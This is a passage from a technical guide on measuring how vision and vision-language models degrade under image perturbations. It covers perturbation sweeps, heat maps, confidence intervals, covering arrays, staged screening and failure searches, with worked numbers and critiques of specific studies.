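The Natural Robustness Toolkit, or NRTK (2026), automates much of this. It is open-source software from the company Kitware, which released version 1.0 in April 2026. It simulates changes in a camera and its surroundings, such as aperture, focal length and atmospheric conditions. The evaluator chooses a perturbation, the parameter to vary, and that parameter's start, stop and step values. The software then runs the model on the whole dataset at each parameter value.

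checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, written for a testing package that includes the toolkit, varies the width of a blur from 1 pixel to 9 in steps of 2. A width of 1 leaves the image unchanged, so the sweep contains its own baseline. The tutorial uses only three images, which is enough to demonstrate the software but not to test a model. It also picks its required level, 0.15, to suit the results. In a real evaluation this would let the evaluator draw the line wherever the model passes, and NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* recommends setting acceptable ranges before any experiment.

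With several parameters, the software tests every combination. Three parameters with five values each need 125 passes over the dataset, or 125,000 predictions for 1,000 images.

When every cell uses the same images, differences between cells come from the perturbation rather than the images. Random patterns, such as noise, can be held fixed for the same reason. *RSPDBench* (2026), a benchmark of degraded satellite images, increases the strength of one noise pattern across three severities, so each curve follows a single defect. That pattern may be unusually harmful, so the sweep is worth repeating with a few others.

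The third step is easy to skip. checkmaite saves the performance figures from a sweep but not the perturbed images, which it can regenerate only if someone has kept the seeds. Wei and colleagues did not keep the seed for each image, so other researchers can repeat their procedure but cannot be sure of recreating the same images.

### Curves for one parameter

With one parameter, the map is a curve of accuracy against that parameter. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) measured how often a detector found cones, barriers and signs at different distances. The detector found all of them within 4 metres, 95.2% at 6 metres, 83.3% at 8 and 64.3% at 10. NRTK treats a gradual slope like this as a sign of robustness, because the model degrades predictably. But accuracy can still fall below what is required. If the requirement were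 80%, the detector would meet it at 8 metres but not at 10, and the average over the four distances (85.7%) would not show this.

The three lower percentages are all consistent with 42 trials per distance. If so, the figure at 10 metres is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

A cliff is a sudden drop in performance at a particular perturbation value. According to NRTK, cliffs are especially worrying because a small change in conditions makes performance fall sharply. An operator just on the safe side of a cliff has almost no margin for measurement error. On a coarse grid, a cliff and a steep slope look alike until the evaluator adds points between the existing ones.

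A plateau is a stretch where a stronger perturbation no longer lowers accuracy, usually because the model has already lost the information it needs. The evaluator should therefore compare the plateau's height with the accuracy of guessing. On questions with four options, a plateau at 25% means the model does no better than guessing. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked 25 open models to predict their own accuracy on degraded images. Most predicted too large a drop under blur and occlusion, often to zero, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the guessing level.

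A model can have a higher plateau even when it can no longer make out the picture. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the strongest blur lowered accuracy on RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, from 92.7% to 56.8%. Among the questions whose answers never changed as the blur increased, accuracy was still 93.3%. The models could evidently answer many questions without the details that blur removes. LLaVA-7B lost an average of 12.4 points across several datasets and Qwen-7B lost 28.4, but LLaVA-7B also kept more of its original answers. Its curve may be flatter partly because it depends less on the picture.

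Some curves rise before they fall, as in the glass blur results described earlier. NRTK suggests that such a rise may mean the model has overfitted to particular conditions, but the evaluator should first rule out chance. When the curves of two models cross, as those of models C and D do between 3 and 4 pixels of blur, the better choice depends on whether the perturbation expected in the intended use is weaker or stronger than at the crossing.

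### Heat maps for two parameters

A robustness map with two parameters is a grid in which each cell has a colour or a number. The table below shows invented accuracies for a classifier under rotation and noise. The required accuracy is 0.80, and cells below it are in bold.

| Noise | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
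| 0.10 | **0.62** | 0.87 | 0.91 | **0.79** | 0.86 |
| 0.15 | **0.41** | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | **0.40** | **0.70** | 0.84 | 0.83 | **0.72** |

The mean accuracy is 0.816, which meets the requirement, yet six of the 25 cells fail. In the 0° column, accuracy falls gradually from 0.94 to 0.84. At −30°, it drops sharply between noise levels 0.05 and 0.10, then levels off near 0.40. The map is also asymmetric. At a noise level of 0.15, accuracy is 0.83 at 30° but only 0.41 at −30°. An evaluator who tested only positive angles, assuming that left and right are equivalent, would have missed the largest failure region. The failure at 15° (0.79) is isolated, since all eight cells around it pass.

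A heat map also makes interactions measurable. For a rotation $a$ and a noise level $b$, one simple measure is

$$I(a,b)=r(a,b)-r(a,0)-r(0,b)+r(0,0)$$

At −30° and noise 0.15, each perturbation alone lowers accuracy by 0.06. If the two losses added, accuracy would be 0.82, but the map shows 0.41, so $I=-0.41$.

*RSPDBench* reports that combined degradations lower performance by up to about 38 percentage points more than the strongest single component does. This is a good reason to test combinations, but the difference isn't quite a measure of interaction. If two degradations each lower performance by 20 points and together lower it by 40, the combined drop is 20 points larger than either single drop without any interaction as the formula defines it.

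The evaluator needs to vary each factor alone as well as both together to separate the two kinds of effect. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026), a study of detection in satellite images, first varies sharpness with noise held at a standard level, then varies noise with sharpness held constant, and then tests eight combinations. Eight combinations require little testing but leave most of the plane unmeasured.

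The order in which software applies two perturbations can matter too. In a real scene, the atmosphere blurs the light before it reaches the camera's sensor, which then adds noise. If software adds the noise first, the blur smooths some of it away. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) acknowledges that applying effects one after the other may not reproduce what happens when they occur together.

### Camera azimuth and elevation

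Some of the earliest two-parameter maps covered camera position. Hamdi and Ghanem rendered 100 computer models of objects from ten classes. They varied the azimuth, the direction from which the camera views the object, through a full circle, and the elevation from −10° to 90°, both in steps of 3°. Each of four networks classified about 4,000 images per object, for a total of 1.6 million predictions. Each cell in a map held the network's confidence in the correct class for one object, not its accuracy over many images.

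The networks are long outdated, but their maps showed failures that an average would have hidden. InceptionV3 was very confident over large areas, but its confidence collapsed in small patches inside them, which Hamdi and Ghanem named "semantic traps". With one teapot, a small turn of the camera took the network's confidence in the right answer from 100% to almost zero. A trap of 25 cells covers only 0.6% of such a map, so even a total loss of confidence there would lower the average confidence by about 0.006.

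Hamdi and Ghanem also averaged the maps of ten cups across the different networks. Holes common to all the networks are more likely to come from the shared training data than from any one design, and they suspected that ImageNet had few pictures of cups from the angles where these holes appeared. Counting the training pictures would test this. Their comparison between networks may overstate ResNet50's robustness relative to InceptionV3's, because they chose objects partly by ResNet's average confidence.

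On a flat map of camera angles, a failure region that crosses 0° azimuth appears as two pieces at opposite edges, because 0° and 360° are the same direction. The map also exaggerates the size of regions at high elevations, since a cell at 60° covers only half as much of the sphere of camera positions as a cell at 0°.

*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested newer models on pictures of 8,200 household objects, taken every 5° of azimuth. Elevation and lighting varied at random, so a dip at one azimuth could come from either. *MOO* (2026), a dataset for recognising individual cattle, combines 16 azimuths with 8 elevations. It isolates the effect of elevation by pooling all the azimuths at each elevation, and the effect of azimuth by pooling all the elevations at each azimuth. Pooling separates the two average effects but can hide one bad combination, which only the full grid of 128 cells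 would show.

Maps like these depend on rendered images. *3DB* (2021), a framework for finding model failures in rendered scenes, reported that its findings in simulation predicted how models behaved in the physical world.

### Noise and rotation together

Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, fine-tuned AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 each on nine versions of a small CIFAR-10 training set, one clean and eight perturbed, which gave 27 classifiers. They then tested each classifier on 69 image sets with zero, one or two perturbations. The pairs combined salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) with Gaussian noise or rotation, applied in both orders.

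For each classifier they reported the mean, lowest and highest accuracy over the 69 sets, and the coefficient of variation:

$$\mathrm{CV}=100\times\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the accuracies and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A low value means that accuracy varies little between conditions.

| Classifier and training images | Mean (%) | Lowest (%) | CV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
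| VGG-19, clean | 91.13 | 86.38 | 3.98 |
| VGG-19, Gaussian then salt-and-pepper noise | 91.18 | 88.94 | 1.83 |
| ResNet-50, clean | 88.56 | 85.46 | 2.56 |
| ResNet-50, salt-and-pepper then Gaussian noise | 81.97 | 81.72 | 0.12 |

The two VGG-19 classifiers have nearly the same mean, but the one trained on noisy images scores 2.6 points higher on its worst set. For five of the eight perturbed training sets, VGG-19's lowest accuracy rose while its mean fell, so an evaluator who looked only at means would have rejected all five.

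Low variation is of little use on its own, however. The last classifier in the table varies the least of all 27, but its best result, 82.18%, is below the worst result of the ResNet-50 trained on clean images.

The flat 82% may be the score of a classifier that guesses at random. Scoring each of the ten classes as a separate yes-or-no question and averaging the results would give such a classifier exactly 82%, because "no" is usually the right answer. This explanation is only a guess, since the formulas in the paper describe ordinary accuracy. If it is right, the flattest ResNet-50 had learned nothing useful, and the 2.6-point gap between the VGG-19 classifiers would be about 13 points of ordinary accuracy.

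The four summary numbers also leave out the position of the worst set, so a reader cannot tell whether VGG-19 performed worst under noise, rotation or both. A heat map of the same data would have shown this.

### Slices for three parameters

With three parameters, the evaluator can draw one heat map of two parameters for each value of the third. Six values of each give six maps of 36 cells, or 216 cells in all. A failure region that extends through the third parameter then appears as a patch in several neighbouring slices. (Four or more parameters need other methods.)

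Every parameter outside the map stays fixed, and the results hold only for those fixed values. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for detecting runways during landing, defines the aircraft's position and attitude by six quantities: the distance to the runway, two angles of the approach path, and pitch, roll and yaw. A heat map of distance against pitch holds the other four fixed, so a map drawn at zero roll does not show how a detector performs when the aircraft is banking at 10°.

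The permitted ranges in *LARD 2.0* also depend on one another. Between 2,500 and 280 metres from the runway, yaw can reach 18.5° and roll 10° in either direction, and segments further out have separate limits. The operational design domain is therefore not a rectangular block. Cells outside it should stay blank so that nobody counts them as failures or successes.

### How much each cell can vary by chance

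An approximate 95% interval for a cell is

$$r(\theta)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(\theta)\,\big(1-r(\theta)\big)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 1.9 points with 1,000 images and 5.9 points with 100. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two models on 100 food photographs at each of 19 settings. With that sample size, the interval at 50% accuracy is plus or minus 9.8 points, which would make many differences between neighbouring severities impossible to interpret from the separate intervals. Comparing the same images at both severities would give a more precise estimate of the difference.

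The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. If a model makes no errors on 100 images, the interval has zero width, although the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

A large map will contain misleading cells even if every interval is calculated correctly. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so in a map of 216 cells, about 11 intervals will miss by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in every cell, the requirement is 85%, and each cell uses 100 images. Each cell has about a 4% chance of scoring below 85%, so the map will show about nine false failures. The lowest cell will typically score around 82%. With 1,000 images per cell, the lowest will be around 87%, and a false failure will be very unlikely.

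These counts are averages over many possible maps. When all the cells are measured on the same images, their chance errors tend to be correlated, so one map may have no misleading cells and another may have thirty. A false hole can then cover several neighbouring cells. A connected patch of slightly low values is weaker evidence of a real hole than it looks, because its cells are not independent tests.

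One way to allow for the number of cells is to widen the intervals until there is at least a 95% chance that all 216 contain the true accuracy for their cells. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.68. At 90% accuracy, the intervals become ±3.5 points with 1,000 images and ±11 points with 100. A cell that falls short of the requirement by more than that is probably a real failure, but many smaller failures will go undetected.

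### Retesting an apparent hole

The isolated 0.79 in the rotation and noise map may be sampling error. If each cell used 100 images and this cell's true value were 0.885, the average of the eight cells around it, it would score 0.79 or lower about 0.45% of the time. Such a low score would be strong evidence of a real drop if the evaluator had singled out the cell in advance. But among 25 such cells with independent errors, at least one would score that low in about 11% of maps, and a map of 216 cells would contain about one on average.

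The evaluator can check whether the hole is real by testing that setting on 1,000 fresh images. A result of 0.88, plus or minus 2.0 points, would mean that the hole was mostly or entirely due to chance. A result of 0.79, plus or minus 2.5 points, would confirm a real dip, but the true value could still be just above or just below the required 0.80.

An evaluator who retests a low-scoring cell needs new images. Rerunning the old images with the same seed gives the same answers, and adding new noise to them doesn't correct for an unlucky selection of images. The evaluator should also leave the first result out of the final estimate, because they picked the cell for its low score.

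Retesting only the cells that scored below the requirement would miss those that passed by chance. A cell with a true accuracy of 0.75 has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.80 or more on 100 images. Cells that scored just above the requirement are therefore worth retesting too, as are the neighbours of any confirmed hole, to find out how far it extends.

Testing on new images can confirm that a model fails under certain simulated conditions, but a real camera may behave differently from the simulation. NRTK calls its perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative" and says they are unsuitable as the only evidence for a model or as a basis for certification. It advises evaluators to use its results to decide which real conditions to collect data on first.

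### Colours and gaps

The colour scale of a map can hide differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracies of 99% and 99.9% look the same, although the first means ten times as many errors. When the required accuracy is very high, it is better to plot error rates on a logarithmic scale. Plotting software often stretches the colours to fit each map, so the worst cell is dark red whether it scores 0.85 or 0.20. Maps of different models therefore need a common scale, with a clear change of colour at the required level and preferably the value printed in each cell.

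Some software also blends the colours between cells, which makes it look as if the model was tested at points where it wasn't. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a model fails on a single image can lie in scattered patches, so a grid can miss them.

### Classes and images inside a cell

Each cell averages over all the classes in the test set, so it can hide poor results on one of them. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared how well vision models identify objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the best, but at the most extreme viewpoints it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands. A class that matters more than the rest, such as pedestrians, needs its own map, with enough images of that class in every cell.

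Each cell also averages over images, so opposite changes can cancel out. Sui, Li and colleagues measured this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025, since revised). They selected 849 questions from a pool of 4,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures, favouring those whose answers changed when the picture was corrupted. They then tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities.

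| Clean picture | Corrupted picture | Share of all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.91 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.04 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.23 |

Corruption changed 12.04% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.82% from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by 7.2 points. It spoiled 23% of the answers that had been right and corrected 10% of those that had been wrong. These rates are higher than an ordinary test set would give because of how Sui and colleagues chose the questions.

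The size of the accuracy drop was also a poor measure of how stable a model's answers were. Falcon2 lost the least accuracy of the 13 models (4.0 points) but changed 26% of its answers, while mPLUG-Owl3 lost 4.9 points and changed only 20%.

Sui and colleagues also scored how well each model's confidence matched its correctness. As severity increased, the score got worse for questions the models had originally answered correctly and better for those they had got wrong. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right. Random switching between options would produce some of the same apparent improvement, which the researchers interpret as instability rather than correction.

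Wei and colleagues examined how much an evaluator can work out after losing the link between each image's clean and perturbed results. If a model gets $a$ of $n$ images right when clean and $b$ right when perturbed, the number $k$ that it gets right both times satisfies

$$\max(0,\,a+b-n)\;\le\;k\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

In the rotation and noise map, accuracy falls from 0.94 on clean images to 0.88 at noise 0.15. With 1,000 images, the number classified correctly both with and without noise, $k$, is between 820 and 880, so the model misclassifies 60 to 120 of the images it classified correctly without noise.

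Even knowing $k$ may not be enough for a system that acts only on confident predictions. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model correctly classifies two clean images of the same class with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the system accepts predictions at 0.8 or above. After perturbation, one prediction is correct with a confidence of 0.6 and the other is wrong with a confidence of 0.8. Accuracy and $k$ are the same whichever image is misclassified, but the effect on the system differs. If the first image is still classified correctly, the system no longer accepts its prediction and can ask a person for help. If the first image is misclassified, the system accepts an error where it used to accept a correct prediction.

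They calculated how large such ambiguities could be in 11,088 combinations of model and condition, on both synthetic corruptions and photographs. Knowing $k$ for each class narrowed the possible range for lost acceptances by 14% to 31% on average, depending on the image source. Adding the full five-way breakdown of answers did not narrow that range further, but it did narrow the range for accepted predictions that became accepted errors in 195 of the 450 combinations they checked in detail.

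An evaluator who saved every prediction can count the cases directly instead of using these bounds. The same records can be used to draw a second map, showing the share of images in each cell that the model got right when clean and wrong when perturbed. That map would average 12.0% on the data of Sui and colleagues, while a map of lost accuracy would average 7.2 percentage points.

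## Covering large perturbation spaces without testing every point

An evaluator can measure a map of two or three perturbations in full, but each further perturbation multiplies the number of combinations to test. With $k$ perturbations at $\ell$ levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are $\ell^k$ combinations. At six levels each, three perturbations give 216 combinations, four give 1,296, and ten give about 60 million.

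Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 images and hardware that makes 1,000 predictions a second. Testing the 216 cells takes less than four minutes, the 1,296 cells about 22 minutes, and the 60 million cells almost two years. If the order in which the software applies the perturbations matters, the 216 cells become 916.

This growth affects a mean score much less than it affects a map. Whether the space has 2,000 cells or 60 million, the evaluator can estimate the mean from 1,000 randomly chosen cells with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points (leaving aside chance errors within the cells). If 300 random cells all meet the requirement, the evaluator can also be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all cells fall short. But in a space of 60 million cells, 1% is 600,000, and the sample doesn't show where those cells might be.

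To find out where a model fails, evaluators can predict the results for untested cells, test a small selection of cells, search for the cells where it performs worst, or prove that a whole range contains no failure.

### Predicting combinations from single and paired perturbations

TestifAI, the testing software from Arif and colleagues, measures every cell with at most two active perturbations and predicts the rest.

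| Perturbations, six levels each | All cells | Cells with at most two active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 91 | 42% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 171 | 13% |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 1,176 | 0.002% |

The simplest way to predict a model's accuracy under combined perturbations is to assume that they act independently and multiply its accuracies under each one. If a model has an accuracy of 0.9 under scaling, 0.8 under higher contrast and 0.7 under blur, its predicted accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under scaling and higher contrast, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three.

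As written, the rule works only for a model that makes no errors on clean images. One of the detectors that Arif and colleagues tested scores 82.2% on clean images. Three perturbations too mild to have any effect would each leave it at 0.822, yet the rule would predict $0.822^3$, or about 0.56, for the three together. Multiplying the shares of clean accuracy that survive each perturbation avoids this problem. With clean accuracy $r_0$ and single-perturbation accuracies $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the corrected prediction is

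$$r_0\cdot\frac{r_1}{r_0}\cdot\frac{r_2}{r_0}\cdot\frac{r_3}{r_0}$$

To check for interactions, Arif and colleagues compare the predictions for pairs with measured results. Let $r(\theta)$ be the accuracy that the independence rule predicts for a cell, and $\hat r(\theta)$ the accuracy measured on $n$ images. Their statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the variance expected from chance:

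$$\chi^2=\sum_{\theta}\frac{\big(\hat r(\theta)-r(\theta)\big)^2}{r(\theta)\,\big(1-r(\theta)\big)/n}$$

If the perturbations are independent, each cell should contribute about 1 on average. With 1,000 images and a prediction of 0.72, a measured accuracy of 0.70 contributes 2 and one of 0.60 contributes 71. With 10,000 images, the same gap between 0.72 and 0.70 contributes 20, so a large test set can lead the evaluator to reject independence over differences too small to matter. The formula also treats the predictions as exact, although they come from measured accuracies that have their own errors.

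Arif and colleagues suggest that three perturbations are probably independent if every pair of them is. Probability theory does not guarantee this, so it is an assumption about models. For example, a model could handle every pair among fog, glare and motion blur but still fail when all three occur together.

For perturbations that do interact, TestifAI uses a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts settings into groups using questions such as "is blur above level 2?" and returns the share of correct predictions in the matching group. Each training example consists of a setting and a 1 or 0 for whether the model classified one image correctly at that setting.

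The forest predicts by averaging accuracies from its training data, so its predictions cannot fall below the lowest accuracy that the evaluator measured with one or two perturbations. If a third perturbation lowers accuracy further at the point where a pair lowers it most, the forest will overestimate accuracy.

TestifAI further reduces the number of predictions by stopping some tests early. It runs the images in batches of 100 and stops once accuracy changes by less than 0.005 from batch to batch over a window of three. Accuracy on 100 images moves in steps of 0.01, so testing stops only after several batches in a row have exactly the same number of correct answers. That can happen by chance, and after 300 images the standard error at 90% accuracy is still 1.7 percentage points.

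Arif and colleagues tried the method on four vision tasks and one language task, with three perturbations each.

| Task and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbations | Predictions saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 98.4 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7 | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 61.6 |
| Objects in street scenes, YOLOv11 | 82.2 | Translation, scale, contrast | 73.2 |
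| Traffic signs, CNN-SE | 97.6 | Darkening, codec error, Gaussian blur | 83 |
| Matching questions, RoBERTa | 91.2 | Synonyms, typos, contractions | 58 |

The paper reports a total saving of 60–80% and an aggregate error below 7%. Leaving out the three-way cells saves 58% on every task, and early stopping accounts for the rest. More than 90% of the errors across the 216 cells are within 10 points of zero, but the forest was trained on 91 of those cells. If the larger errors all fall among the other 125, up to a sixth of those predictions could be off by more than 10 points.

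The error also depends on the region. Arif and colleagues divided the space into eight blocks of 27 cells. In the mildest block, they measured 19 cells and predicted the other 8. In the block where all three perturbations are at level 3 or above, they predicted all 27, and the error reached 0.109. This is the error in the block's average, so single cells may be further off.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of its errors, which matters for safety. It defines error as predicted accuracy minus actual accuracy but calls positive errors pessimistic. By that formula, a positive error means the prediction was too optimistic, so a reader who trusts the wording could mistake an overestimate for a safety margin. If the 0.109 is positive, as printed, a block with a predicted accuracy of 0.85 would actually average about 0.74.

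Single and paired perturbations are still a good choice of training data. With both three and four perturbations, training on them gave smaller errors than training on the same number of randomly chosen cells. Adding some three-way tests reduced the errors further, and Arif and colleagues recommend adding them when the evaluator suspects a three-way interaction. It seems wise to measure a few randomly chosen three-way cells even without that suspicion, because an evaluator may have no reason to suspect an interaction before seeing one.

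### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests in which, for any $t$ perturbations, every combination of their levels appears at least once. In an example from Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing*, ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, but 13 well-chosen tests cover all eight settings of every group of three switches, 960 combinations in total.

For three perturbations at six levels each, a covering array can cover every pair of levels in 36 tests. The evaluator runs each combination of blur and noise once, and arranges the rotation levels so that each appears once with every blur level and once with every noise level. TestifAI needs 91 tests for the same perturbations, but it tests each pair with the third switched off, so a low result is easier to attribute. A covering array usually applies all three at once, so the evaluator needs further tests to find out which of them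 caused a failure.

The guarantee depends on how many perturbations must combine to cause a failure. Kuhn explains that passing all five-way tests justifies confidence if every failure involves at most five factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) applies covering arrays to object detectors and acknowledges that a $t$-way array can miss failures that require more than $t$ factors, so testers usually add random tests. If a failure occurs in only one of the 216 cells, an array of 36 tests has about a one in six chance of including that cell.

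The US standards institute NIST describes combinatorial coverage as a property of the test set. A covering array has 100% coverage by definition, even if the model fails every test in it. Covering arrays come from ordinary software testing, where running a faulty combination once will often expose the fault. A vision model may fail on some images and not on others at the same setting, so each test needs enough images.

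Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how many failures a small selection of tests misses. They gave four models 1,500 written questions about pictures. They combined five kinds of image change with five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which makes 400 combinations per question. After running all of them, they could take any smaller selection and count the failures it would have missed.

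Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination of perturbations on 26–29% of the questions that they answered correctly under each perturbation alone. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the individual results for these questions were failures, so an average over the combinations would have been above 99.4% and would not have shown that so many questions were affected.

Covering arrays of 25 combinations found 53–57% of the affected questions. Testing the strongest combinations first found 65–68% with the same number of tests, and testing in an order based on other models' failures found about 80%. But 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations failed at some milder one. Half of the changes affect text, so the percentages may not carry over to models that use only images. They still show that a covering array with complete pairwise coverage can miss many failures.

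### Screening in stages

Another way to select tests is to test perturbations one at a time first, then combine only the most harmful ones. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Its perturbation space covers the camera image, the layout of the scene and the robot's movements, with 33 adjustable properties and 268 values in total.

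In the first stage, they tested each of the 268 values alone on 18 representative scenarios, using two reference models. For each property, they kept the values that lowered performance most and those that separated the two models most clearly.

In the second stage, they combined perturbations, testing 7 combinations of broad categories and then 15 combinations of specific factors. They wanted combinations that harm both reference models. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the shares of performance that the two models lose, the selection score is essentially their harmonic mean:

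$$\frac{2}{1/D_1+1/D_2}$$

The harmonic mean of losses of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.50, while that of 0.9 and 0.1 is only 0.18, although both pairs have the same ordinary mean. Xiao and colleagues excluded combinations that caused a total loss for both models, and kept the highest-scoring combination for one, two and three categories.

In the third stage, they ran these three combinations on all 270 scenarios with 12 models. On a scale where 100 means no loss of performance, the models averaged 9.3. The screening deliberately picks harmful combinations, so this figure does not estimate average robustness over the perturbation space. It is not a worst case either, because the screening discards the combinations that defeat both reference models completely.

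Average scores fell from 16.5 with one category to 8.5 with two and 2.9 with three. The number of individual factors also rose, from two to four to eight, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from mixing categories. The ranking of models also changed: X-VLA scored highest under the first combination, at 52.4, but scored only 3.5 and 0.9 under the other two.

Staged screening reduces the number of tests, but it can miss the interactions that an evaluator most needs to find. The first stage may drop a camera shift that is harmless alone but disastrous when combined with poor lighting. The choice of combinations also depends on two reference models, and another model may have different weaknesses. The low scores are good evidence that the selected combinations are harmful, but they don't show that the omitted ones are safe.

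### Searching for failures

A search uses the results so far to choose the next test. In *DEEPHYPERION*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built a search program whose output looks a lot like a robustness map. In one experiment, they tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had 99.8% accuracy. The axes of one map were the boldness of a digit and how broken its line was.

DeepHyperion begins with real images of the digit 5, which it converts into curves that it can edit. It then repeats the following steps until time runs out:

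1. Choose a filled cell at random and slightly change the shape of the digit in it.
2. Run the classifier on the new digit and subtract the highest confidence in any wrong class from the confidence in the right one. A negative result means a misclassification.
3. Measure the new digit's boldness and discontinuity to find the cell where it belongs.
4. Keep the new digit if the cell is empty or if its result is lower than that of the digit already there.

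Each cell therefore holds the worst digit found for that combination of features. After an hour, DeepHyperion had found misclassified digits in an average of more than 100 cells per pair of features, on grids of up to 25 by 25 cells.

DeepHyperion marks a cell as a failure if the classifier gets even one digit in it wrong, though the classifier might get 999 out of 1,000 ordinary digits right in that cell. A robustness map would instead show average accuracy in each cell. Running DeepHyperion's search for longer can add failures to its map but never remove them. An empty cell on its map means only that the search found no digit with those features.

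Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculated the share of generated digits in each cell that the classifier got wrong. This is closer to a failure rate, but it doesn't measure average accuracy in use. The search creates new digits by altering ones it kept because the classifier got them wrong or nearly did, so failures are probably more common among the generated digits than among ordinary ones. To draw a robustness map over the same axes, an evaluator would need a representative sample of digits for each cell.

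Searches can also look for whole cells with low accuracy. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for combinations that lower performance a lot while keeping the inputs similar to the originals. Few combinations are best on both counts, so it looks for the Pareto front, the set of combinations that no other combination beats on one count without being worse on the other. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best combinations found so far, mixes and alters their severity levels, and tests the results.

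To check the search, the team ran all 1,296 combinations of four perturbations on four tasks, one of them involving images. The search was up to 2.15 times as fast as other search methods, but it still had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations to find the entire front. The team also tuned the algorithm on the same four tasks, so it may do worse on a new one. Without a full grid for comparison, an evaluator can't tell when the front is complete.

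### The Airbus runway-landing study

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) searched continuous ranges of roll and contrast instead of a fixed grid. They tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway and could serve as a backup when satellite navigation or radio guidance fails.

The system has two main parts, a YOLOv8-Pose detector and a geometric solver. The detector finds the runway and marks its four corners, and the system keeps the highest-confidence detection if its confidence is at least 0.25. The solver then uses the corners' known positions on the ground to work out where the camera must be for them to appear where they do in the picture. The error is the straight-line distance between the aircraft's estimated and true positions, and Theau and Ducoffe set its limit at 1,000 m.

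Small mistakes in the corners can cause large errors in position. On 1,000 unperturbed images, the standard solver had a median error of about 70 m when given the true corners and 201 m when given the detector's corners.

Theau and Ducoffe ran the perturbation tests on 100 random images from LARD 2.0, the runway benchmark. They rotated the images by up to 30° in either direction, because airliners rarely bank more steeply in normal operation. They consider up to 5° typical of light turbulence and crosswinds, and 10–15° typical of heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres. In a second set of tests, they also varied the contrast, over ranges from 0.9–1.1 to 0.4–2.5 times the original.

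The survival rate is the share of images whose position error stayed within 1,000 m even at the worst setting the search found for that image. It is a form of worst-case accuracy that uses an error limit instead of a correct label.

#### Dividing the range into rectangles

The search program, GeoRobust, uses DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". This method tests points in different parts of the range, selects the parts that look most promising, and divides those further. The parts are intervals when there is one parameter and rectangles when there are two.

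The method assumes that the error can't change faster than some rate $L$, in metres per degree. If the error at the centre of an interval is $e$ and the interval extends $w$ degrees to either side, the error inside it is at most

$$e+Lw$$

$L$ is not known in advance, so DIRECT allows for every possible value. An interval is potentially optimal if some value of $L$ makes its upper limit the highest of all the intervals.

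As an invented example, suppose the roll range from −15° to 15° is split into three equal intervals centred on −10°, 0° and 10°, where the errors are 200 m, 300 m and 700 m. Because the intervals are equally wide, the one around 10° has the highest limit whatever $L$ is, and the search divides it into three. If the largest new error is 900 m, at 13.3°, the small interval there has the highest limit when $L$ is below 180 m per degree, and the wide one around 0° has the highest limit when $L$ is above that, so both are promising. The interval around −10° never has the highest limit, because the equally wide one around 0° has a larger error.

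Theau and Ducoffe tracked the share of the range in potentially optimal parts. For roll between −15° and 15°, it dropped from 100% to less than 20% within ten iterations, so they say that the search pruned over 80% of the space. They describe the discarded regions as mathematically safe and say that the remaining ones must contain the worst case.

The selection rule does not justify either statement. In the example, the search sets aside the interval around −10°, but if the error can change by 300 m per degree, it could reach 1,700 m there. Such an interval may become potentially optimal again once the search has divided the others. The 80% therefore measures how strongly the search concentrated its effort, not how much of the range the aircraft could safely use.

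#### Results against gradient and random search

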